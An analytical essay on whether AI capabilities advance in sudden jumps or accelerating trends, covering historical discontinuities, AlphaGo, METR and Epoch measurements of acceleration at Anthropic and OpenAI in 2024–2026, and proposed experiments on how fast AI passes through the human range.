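A jump can also mark the start of a faster trend. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Book production in western Europe began growing faster without a clear jump, as its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press was invented.

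The survey covers two trends in AI. Chess programs on the Swedish rating list made no jump of ten or more years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, a neural network whose results in the 2012 ImageNet contest helped start the present era of AI. But the contest had only two earlier years of results, which is very little to judge a trend from.

### A base rate from 50 technologies

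The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article, and thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the 19 discontinuities big.

Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes such a jump. Technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to make it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever came later. He therefore put the chance at about 1% a year for a technology that does jump. For AI he raised these figures to roughly 30% and 2%, based on his forecasting experience rather than a calculation.

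Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. A researcher who worked on the AI Impacts survey thought that one of his guesses was too low. The survey covered seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and it found large, robust jumps in three of them, which is more than a third. But the researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics includes many technologies, so it is more likely to contain at least one jump than a narrow category such as condoms. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, though the comparison is weak because it rests on only 50 cases.

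Another critic rejected the whole distinction, arguing that almost any development, even the Industrial Revolution, looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from. The critic thought a better test was whether the people affected had time to react, since a few specialists may have watched a number rise steadily for years while everyone else was taken by surprise.

Even if the 10% figure is right, it applies to jumps equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Its relevance to AI depends on how fast that rate was.

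### Why fast trends hardly ever jump by this measure

Suppose the best chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, and a new program is 400 points above last year's record. That equals 400/50 = 8 years of progress. One year has passed, so the program is 7 years ahead of the trend. It would score 91% against the previous champion, but a 7-year lead is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

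Time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI agents complete in half of their attempts, grow much faster. Suppose they double every six months, and a new model's horizon is eight times the record set three months earlier. That is three doublings, or 18 months of progress, in three months, so the model is only 15 months ahead of the trend.

A jump of ten years would require 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase, plus a little more for the time since the last record. That would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 12 million hours, or about 6,000 years of full-time work.

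The size of jump needed to count as a discontinuity therefore depends heavily on the speed of the trend. In a technology that doubles every decade, the same eightfold improvement would be 30 years ahead of the trend, minus the time since the last record. On a trend as fast as AI's, jumps will hardly ever count as discontinuities by this measure, even if one model changes what AI can do within weeks.

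A sudden increase in spending would also rarely produce a discontinuity. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, a reader imagined a secret American project that spent a trillion dollars on AI when the leading projects cost about 100 million dollars, a 10,000-fold difference. The computing power used to train leading models was then growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

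So the absence of a ten-year jump in AI is weak evidence that progress has been smooth. A smaller jump can still matter a great deal, because one year's progress may take AI from the level of a good professional to beyond the best person.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Handicap games provide the longest record of Go programs before AlphaGo. Between 2008 and 2013, the handicap that programs needed to beat professionals fell from nine stones to three, or by 1.2 stones a year. At that rate, programs should have been able to win without a handicap around the start of 2016. AlphaGo did so in October 2015, close to the date this trend implies.

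A win shows only that a program was at least as strong as its opponent on the day, and AlphaGo was well above other programs. In tests that DeepMind published in 2016, the full system, running on many machines, was rated 3,140. That was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, which was rated 1,929.

The same tests give a rough way to convert the gap into years. A version of AlphaGo that ran on one machine was rated 2,890, which was 961 points above Crazy Stone. When Crazy Stone received four extra stones, this version won 77% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. The four stones were worth around 750 points, or nearly 190 each. Earlier programs had been gaining 1.2 stones a year, or about 225 points, so a gap of 1,211 points is equivalent to 5.4 years of progress. This is well below ten years, and subtracting the time since the last record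 would reduce it further.

The two calculations disagree partly because other programs had apparently made little progress since 2013. If so, AlphaGo caught up with the trend and also went somewhat beyond it. AI Impacts' method would count only the progress beyond the trend.

More hardware explains some of the rise. The full system used 176 graphics chips, while the version on one machine used eight. The extra chips account for 250 points, or about 1.1 years, which leaves 4.3 years. This adjusts only for the hardware used during a game, and the smaller version still benefited from weeks of training on 50 graphics chips.

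The difference in effort may explain the rest. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo had 20 authors, while Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone on his own. If each of the 20 worked on AlphaGo for one year, they did as much work as one programmer does in 20 years. Extra people rarely produce proportionally more progress, but four or five years of progress is not surprising for that much work. AlphaGo was therefore a jump of a few years in calendar time, but may not have been a jump relative to the resources that went into it.

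By October 2017, two years after AlphaGo's first win, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. That is a gain of about 2,000 points, more than four times the earlier rate. Ratings from games between similar programs may exaggerate the gain, but faster progress describes those two years better than a single jump does.

### Software since 2024

The faster progress in software since 2024 could reflect a jump by one exceptional model, a change in the rate of progress, or a change in the measurements rather than the models.

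According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came close to the arrival of reasoning models, which rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

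Dividing the models by type gives a similar result. Epoch AI reports that since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. In a broader comparison, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best description combined a single jump with a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

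The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, fitted one straight line with no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models to work under such restrictions. If that is right, progress sped up mainly on the kinds of work that developers trained AI to do.

METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks made the acceleration in time horizons look larger, but it cannot explain all of it. On the original tasks alone, time horizons doubled every 196 days for models since 2019 and every 109 days for those since 2024.

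A subtler artefact could affect both series. Benchmark designers respond to what models can do, and developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. If designers and developers both began to concentrate on programming and mathematics in 2024, the index and the time horizons would speed up together even if AI's progress at other work did not speed up as much. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

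A break in the trend is also easy to find by accident. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers, and a single unusual model at the end of the series can be enough to produce the bend. A bend is more convincing when later models continue along the new line, as they have since 2024.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of computing budgets.

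Suppose, for example, that total computing power triples every year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. The computing power for reinforcement learning grows 30-fold in the first year and 15-fold in the second. In the third year it can grow at most sixfold, even if reinforcement learning takes all the computing power, and after that it can only triple each year. Progress would speed up for a few years and then return to its earlier rate, and every level of performance would arrive somewhat sooner than on the old trend.

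The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, compared with about 3.5 months in the post. METR had changed its tasks again by then, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

METR looked for a second acceleration inside Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

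Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis of scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

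When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

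Outsiders cannot check most of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. The published scores support the claim that progress sped up, but the conclusion that AI caused the speedup rests largely on METR's judgement.

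If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. Suppose compute contributes 5 index points a year and better methods contribute 10. If compute doesn't grow faster, better methods would have to contribute 25 points, 2.5 times as much, for the total to double from 15 to 30.

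Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of each. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast with the same experiments then takes about six times as much labour (2.5 squared). Cotra's range is four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times now, because new improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Neither figure is independent evidence that AI caused the acceleration, since the calculation assumes that it did and staff may misjudge their own speed.

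Another explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had already made. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index came from OpenAI's models and was not visible in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both doublings. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

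A trend that tracks the best model at each date can also speed up when a company whose models improve faster takes the lead, even if no company changes its own pace. Revenue shows a similar effect. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, revenue growth across the leading companies increased from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025.

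In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

This is evidence against the idea that AI companies speed up as soon as AI writes most of their code. It does not refute METR's finding, because Google used a different index and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. Google's position became less clear in late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of its laboratory, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

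### A jump at Claude Mythos

Anthropic's scores could also mean that one model accounts for much of the change. Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model than Anthropic's earlier ones, appeared in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of its usual progress in the two months before the release, which puts Mythos about six months ahead of trend. Anthropic's own calculation puts it about five months ahead, since it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year.

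Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came out later, was only one point above the old trend. If all of Anthropic's research had suddenly sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, so its score fits better with a jump that came from making a larger model. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic attributed the rise at the time to advances by human researchers, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely.

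*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph from METR's assessment in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to start using it, raised the figure to 1.69.

| Analysis of Anthropic's scores | Later slope compared with the earlier one |
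|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's range of alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay's jump with a ten-week delay | 1.69 times |

All these figures are above one, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the change. Later Opus models rose even faster than the Mythos line, at almost 35 points a year. dprkay suspects that Anthropic used Mythos to help train them and that they were therefore catching up with the earlier jump. That rate cannot last long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The error bars are wide enough that the apparent change could be noise.

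A year of data may not be enough to choose between the accounts. In an invented example, an index that had been rising by 15 points a year rises by 30 in one year.

| Account | First year | Second year, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| The slope doubles at the start | 30 points | 30 points |
| Old slope for six months, a jump of 10 points, then 25 points a year | 30 points | 25 points |
| Old slope throughout, with one jump of 15 points | 30 points | 15 points |

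The total for the first year is the same in every row. The shape of the curve within that year could help distinguish the accounts, but companies release only a few models a year and each score has an error of several points. The forecast for the second year is lowest under the single-jump account, which also fits Anthropic's later scores worst.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. The loss falls as predictions improve, and it saturates more slowly than a benchmark does.

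In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Over nine months, the steeper line falls by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. This lead is far larger than Mythos's five or six months on Anthropic's index, mainly because the loss had been falling slowly before.

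*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss had hardly moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Models became much more capable during that time because OpenAI improved the later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). At 15 points a year, that difference is almost a year and a half of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) confirms that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This limits what a break in the loss can show about AI's ability to do useful work.

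The break may also reflect delayed progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power it could not exploit before. The loss would then fall quickly for a while even if AI had not made the researchers any faster.

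That explanation fits the long plateau and the date of the break. If it is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements, whereas an acceleration driven by AI should continue. The measurement is also open to doubt. The sample of code was small, and GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which could affect the comparison if OpenAI did not correct for it. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

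The capability indexes do not show the same break. In early December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without an equal rise in its benchmark scores. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold change in the loss is poor evidence that AI has begun to cross the human range seven times as fast, or even twice as fast.

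## Data that would test these patterns

People who think AI passes through human ability quickly can cite the last months of progress in Go, and people who think it does so slowly can cite chess. A fairer test would use tasks that researchers choose before they know the result. They could pick about twenty on which AI is still worse than the median practitioner, meaning the middle performer among people who regularly do the task, and publish their predictions in advance. Three hypotheses to test are:

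1. Short passage: on most of the tasks, AI takes less than two years to get from beating the median practitioner to beating the best person.
2. Long passage: on most of the tasks, this takes more than five years.
3. Stepwise progress: AI improves little at a kind of task until it learns a new concept, then gains much more from each attempt.

The limits of two and five years are arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops anyone from deciding later that the roughly four and a half years for contest programming was short or long. If most passages take between two and five years, the first two hypotheses are wrong. Stepwise progress can produce a passage of any length, so testing for it requires other measurements.

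| Measurement | Short passage | Long passage | Stepwise progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from median practitioner to best person | Under two years on most tasks | Over five years on most tasks | Any length |
| Share of practitioners whom each new model beats on fixed tasks | Goes from 50% to 100% within a few releases | Rises slowly over many releases | Barely changes, then rises quickly after one release |
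| Score by number of attempts on an unseen task | No prediction | No prediction | Nearly flat until the system finds the rule, then steep |
| Effect of explaining the rule at the start | No prediction | No prediction | The flat part disappears and the steep part stays the same |
| Progress relative to computing power and research effort | Passages are short even where both grow slowly | Passages are long even where both grow quickly | Large gains follow new methods without a matching rise in either |
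| Result that would refute it | Half or more of the tasks take at least two years | Half or more take at most five years | Scores rise steadily before the system finds the rule, or explaining the rule makes no difference |

The first two rows have an advantage because they only require ranking AI against people. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which every point means the same improvement, and that no such scale exists. A crossing time avoids this problem because the date AI first beats the best person is the same on any scale that ranks the two correctly.

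Researchers would also have to include tasks on which AI has passed the median practitioner but not the best person by the time the study ends. Suppose AI passes the median practitioner on all twenty tasks at about the same time, then beats the best person on eight of them within two years. If it still hasn't beaten the best person on the other twelve after three years, the short-passage hypothesis has failed, even though the average for the eight finished tasks would appear to support it.

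### Existing and missing measurements

To date when an AI system enters and leaves the human range, researchers need scores from many people who have the same instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts as the AI. Chess and Codeforces have full distributions of scores, but only for people who compete. METR usually has about four human attempts at each software task, and it notes that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

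A random sample of a few hundred practitioners is enough to estimate median performance but not top performance. A random sample of 100 people has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of including anyone from the top 0.1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 people. Researchers would do better to use a random sample to estimate the median and invite known champions to measure top performance.

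Old and new models also need to attempt the same tasks. METR (2026) did not rerun any model from before 2023 on its revised tasks, so its trend since 2019 combines results from two sets of tasks. METR publishes its raw data but says it measures some models late and skips others.

*TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, ran models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of tasks. To look for a change in the trend, the researchers considered every release date with at least three models on each side. They fitted separate lines before and after each date, then chose the date where two lines most improved on the fit of a single line. The trend in the compute multiplier changed in December 2025. The best date for the performance multiplier was also in December 2025, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Even with the same tasks and models,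 whether researchers find a change in the trend can depend on how they score the results.

Epoch AI applied a stricter test to its finding that progress had sped up, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and comparing how well each predicted the next six months. Several curves that bend upwards did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. It said the main limit on its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide range of models.

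Testing whether progress comes in steps requires learning curves, which show how a score changes with each attempt at an unfamiliar task. EdgeBench tracks agents for twelve hours, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions people and AI take in new games, but neither tracks both people and AI through long practice at the same task.

Keeping tasks both unfamiliar and unchanged from year to year is hard. METR points out that developers can train models on any task a program can score. Test designers therefore have to keep a fixed set of tasks secret or use a program that generates new tasks of the same difficulty.

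The tasks must also be hard enough that the best systems don't solve them all. One option is to use long tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Another is to use tasks without a maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people spent eight hours trying to speed up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because the comparison measures the time taken to reach the same result, it does not depend on how much a given gain in the program's speed is worth.

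Finally, researchers need records of the computing power and research effort behind each crossing. If a crossing takes 100 person-years of research, ten people need ten years and a hundred people might need only one. With the larger team, the crossing would look ten times as fast although it was no easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest.

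The poorest data are on efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli considers anything from a 1.5-fold to a 7.5-fold improvement per year plausible. In 49% of his simulations, AI research kept speeding itself up without more computing power or staff. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

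AI companies have much better records than outsiders do. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted some of its records from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers progress faster. Companies could publish yearly growth in staff and computing power without describing their methods.

### What one success curve cannot show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a single METR success curve cannot establish how an agent's hazard changes during a task. The hazard is the agent's failure rate at a given point in a task, provided it has not already failed. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the hazard might be highest early on and drop once the agent understands the task. That pattern would fit stepwise progress well, but confirming it would take more than the curve alone.

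Suppose an agent has these results:

| Task length | Success rate | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 36.5% | 11% |

One explanation is that all tasks are equally hard and the agent's failure rate falls as it works. Another is that half the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The second explanation produces exactly the same numbers, even though the failure rate never changes within a task. As tasks get longer, the agent succeeds at fewer of the hard ones, so a larger share of its successes comes from easy ones.

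Zhao proves that constant failure rates can always explain a curve of METR's type if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. No curve of this type can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares two formulas for estimating AI models' time horizons on a collection of mathematical programming problems. One is METR's, and the other assumes that a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two formulas ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of roughly the same size, so the results gave little reason to prefer either.

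#### Repeated runs

Running the agent twice on each task can separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent succeeds in 50% of its runs on one-hour tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard, both runs succeed 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If half are easy (90% success) and half are hard (10% success), both runs succeed 41% of the time, because an agent that succeeds once has probably been given an easy task.

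That 41% is also the success rate for one run on a two-hour task. When the failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. Zhao turns this into a general test:

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

The number k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task and above 1 if it rises. The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

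METR already runs each agent several times, so Zhao could apply the test to its public data. He found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and for the five strongest models in METR's original data, they seemed to rise. In the newer data, nine of ten strong models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when he used only tasks with measured human times.

#### Step-level records

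Even repeated runs cannot show what happens within a task unless the task's first hour is as hard as a separate one-hour task. METR's data cannot show whether this is true because each task has only one length.

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which every step has a known answer. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. In the first of four experiments, the language model Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48.

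Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). A longer task can therefore be harder from the first steps. If records show only whether the agent finished, researchers cannot distinguish this from a failure rate that rises as the agent works.

These were small models on an artificial task, and software agents may behave differently. But the remedy takes little extra work for a benchmark that already repeats its runs. For some tasks, its designers could create short and long versions that begin the same way, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They could then tell whether an agent really does better once it has understood a task.

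### How many releases a change of pace requires

The doubling time of METR's horizons may have fallen from 7 months to 3.6. These correspond to 12/7 = 1.71 and 12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings a year, a difference of 1.62. To detect it, researchers can plot the number of doublings against release date and fit a straight line. If individual models typically lie s doublings from the line, the standard error of its slope is

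error = s / √(sum of squared distances between each release date and the average date)

For n releases spaced evenly over T years, the squared deviations of the release dates from their mean add up to T² × n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)). Twelve releases over one year give 1.18. With a scatter of 0.5 doublings around the trend, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.5/√1.18, or 0.46 doublings a year. The difference of 1.62 doublings a year is 3.5 times the standard error, so these data would probably be enough to detect it.

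Four releases over four months give a sum of only 0.062 and an error of 2.0 doublings a year. If the measured rate were 3.33 doublings a year, the 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 7.3, so the data could not rule out zero progress.

| Releases | Period | Error in doublings a year | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 2.0 | 13% |
| 12 | 4 months | 1.4 | 22% |
| 12 | 1 year | 0.46 | 94% |
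| 24 | 2 years | 0.17 | Over 99% |

The last column assumes a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an exactly known earlier trend. Waiting longer is the most effective way to reduce the error. It helps much more than adding releases, since even twelve models in four months provide little information about the trend. This makes it hard to detect a change early.

The change would be harder to detect in real data than in this example. If researchers also have to estimate the old rate from twelve releases in the previous year, the chance of detecting the change falls from 94% to about 70%. The scatter may also be larger. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.9 doublings for that model. If every model had an error of that size, researchers with a year of monthly releases would detect the change slightly less than half the time.

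Smaller changes take longer to detect. Doubling times of 131 and 110 days imply growth rates that differ by only 0.53 doublings a year, barely more than the error after twelve monthly releases.

Tracking individual improvements inside a company could reveal a change in pace sooner than tracking its model releases. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell whether they arrive at a constant rate or at one that rises with AI's capability. With a 5% error rate and the paper's illustrative settings, their formula gives about 29 improvements if each raises capability by 10%, and about 130 if each raises it by 1%.

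An observer would get the answer earlier from the smaller improvements, because capability grows less than fourfold over 130 improvements of 1%, but 16-fold over 29 improvements of 10%. However, the calculation assumes that the observer knows the initial rate and sees every improvement when it happens. Li and colleagues note that real observers see papers, experiments and model releases instead.

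### An experiment with a new game and an unfamiliar codebase

One team could test stepwise progress within a few months, without waiting for new models. The test would need a game that nobody has played, with a hidden rule that takes time to discover and enough strategy that players keep improving after they discover it. The ARC-AGI-3 games are less suitable because they offer little to practise once a player knows the rules.

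The team would recruit people and choose several AI models, old and new, then randomly assign each person and each AI run to one of three groups:

- One group gets only the basic controls.
- Another also gets a short explanation of the hidden rule.
- A control group gets a text of the same length that doesn't help.

The control text matters because Zhao's results suggest that longer instructions alone can change a model's performance.

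After every ten games, players would predict what happens in several new positions where only someone who knows the rule would answer correctly. Understanding needs its own measure because a sudden rise in the score doesn't prove that a player has learned a new concept. The team can test a copy of an AI system and then delete the copy, so the system doesn't learn from the questions. People can't be copied, so some of them should skip the tests to show whether the questions help.

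The team could then measure how many games a player needs to find the rule, how much each later game improves their score, and how many games they play per hour. Invented results might look like this:

| Player | Games before finding the rule | Time to find it | Gain per game afterwards | Games per hour | Practice speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 15 | 1.5 hours | 2 points | 10 | 20 points an hour |
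| Older model | 600 | 3 hours | 0.5 points | 200 | 100 points an hour |
| Newer model | 60 | 18 minutes | 0.5 points | 200 | 100 points an hour |

In this example, the newer model learns the concept ten times as fast as the older one but practises no faster. It needs four times as many games as a person to find the rule, but finds it sooner because it plays faster. A test that recorded only the final score would not show these differences.

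If progress is stepwise, players without the explanation should improve little until they pass the prediction test, then improve as fast as those who had the explanation from the start. The hypothesis fails if their scores rise steadily before they pass, or if the explanation doesn't help. The team should compare individual runs, aligned at the point where each player passed the test, because an average could hide sudden improvements. It should also use about ten games with different rules, since more runs of one game would be weak evidence about others.

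The same design works for software. The team could write a private program of perhaps 20,000 lines with one unusual convention, such as requiring a separate approval step before a change to stored data takes effect. Programmers and AI agents would work through 24 small repairs in random order, each of which would take a person about 20 minutes, or eight hours in total. Many of the repairs would fail hidden tests if the participant didn't understand the convention. As in the game, some participants would get an explanation of the convention at the start, and others would get a text of the same length about something else.

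Between repairs, participants would predict how short pieces of code behave, to show when they have understood the convention. A few repairs should come in short and long versions that share the same first part, with a checkpoint at the end of that part. If agents do worse on the shared part in the long version, the length of the task is making it harder, and the team should not mistake this for slow learning.

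People and agents need to keep their notes and memories between repairs, because an agent that starts afresh each time cannot practise. Running some agents without their notes would show how much of the agents' improvement comes from learning and how much from repeated attempts.
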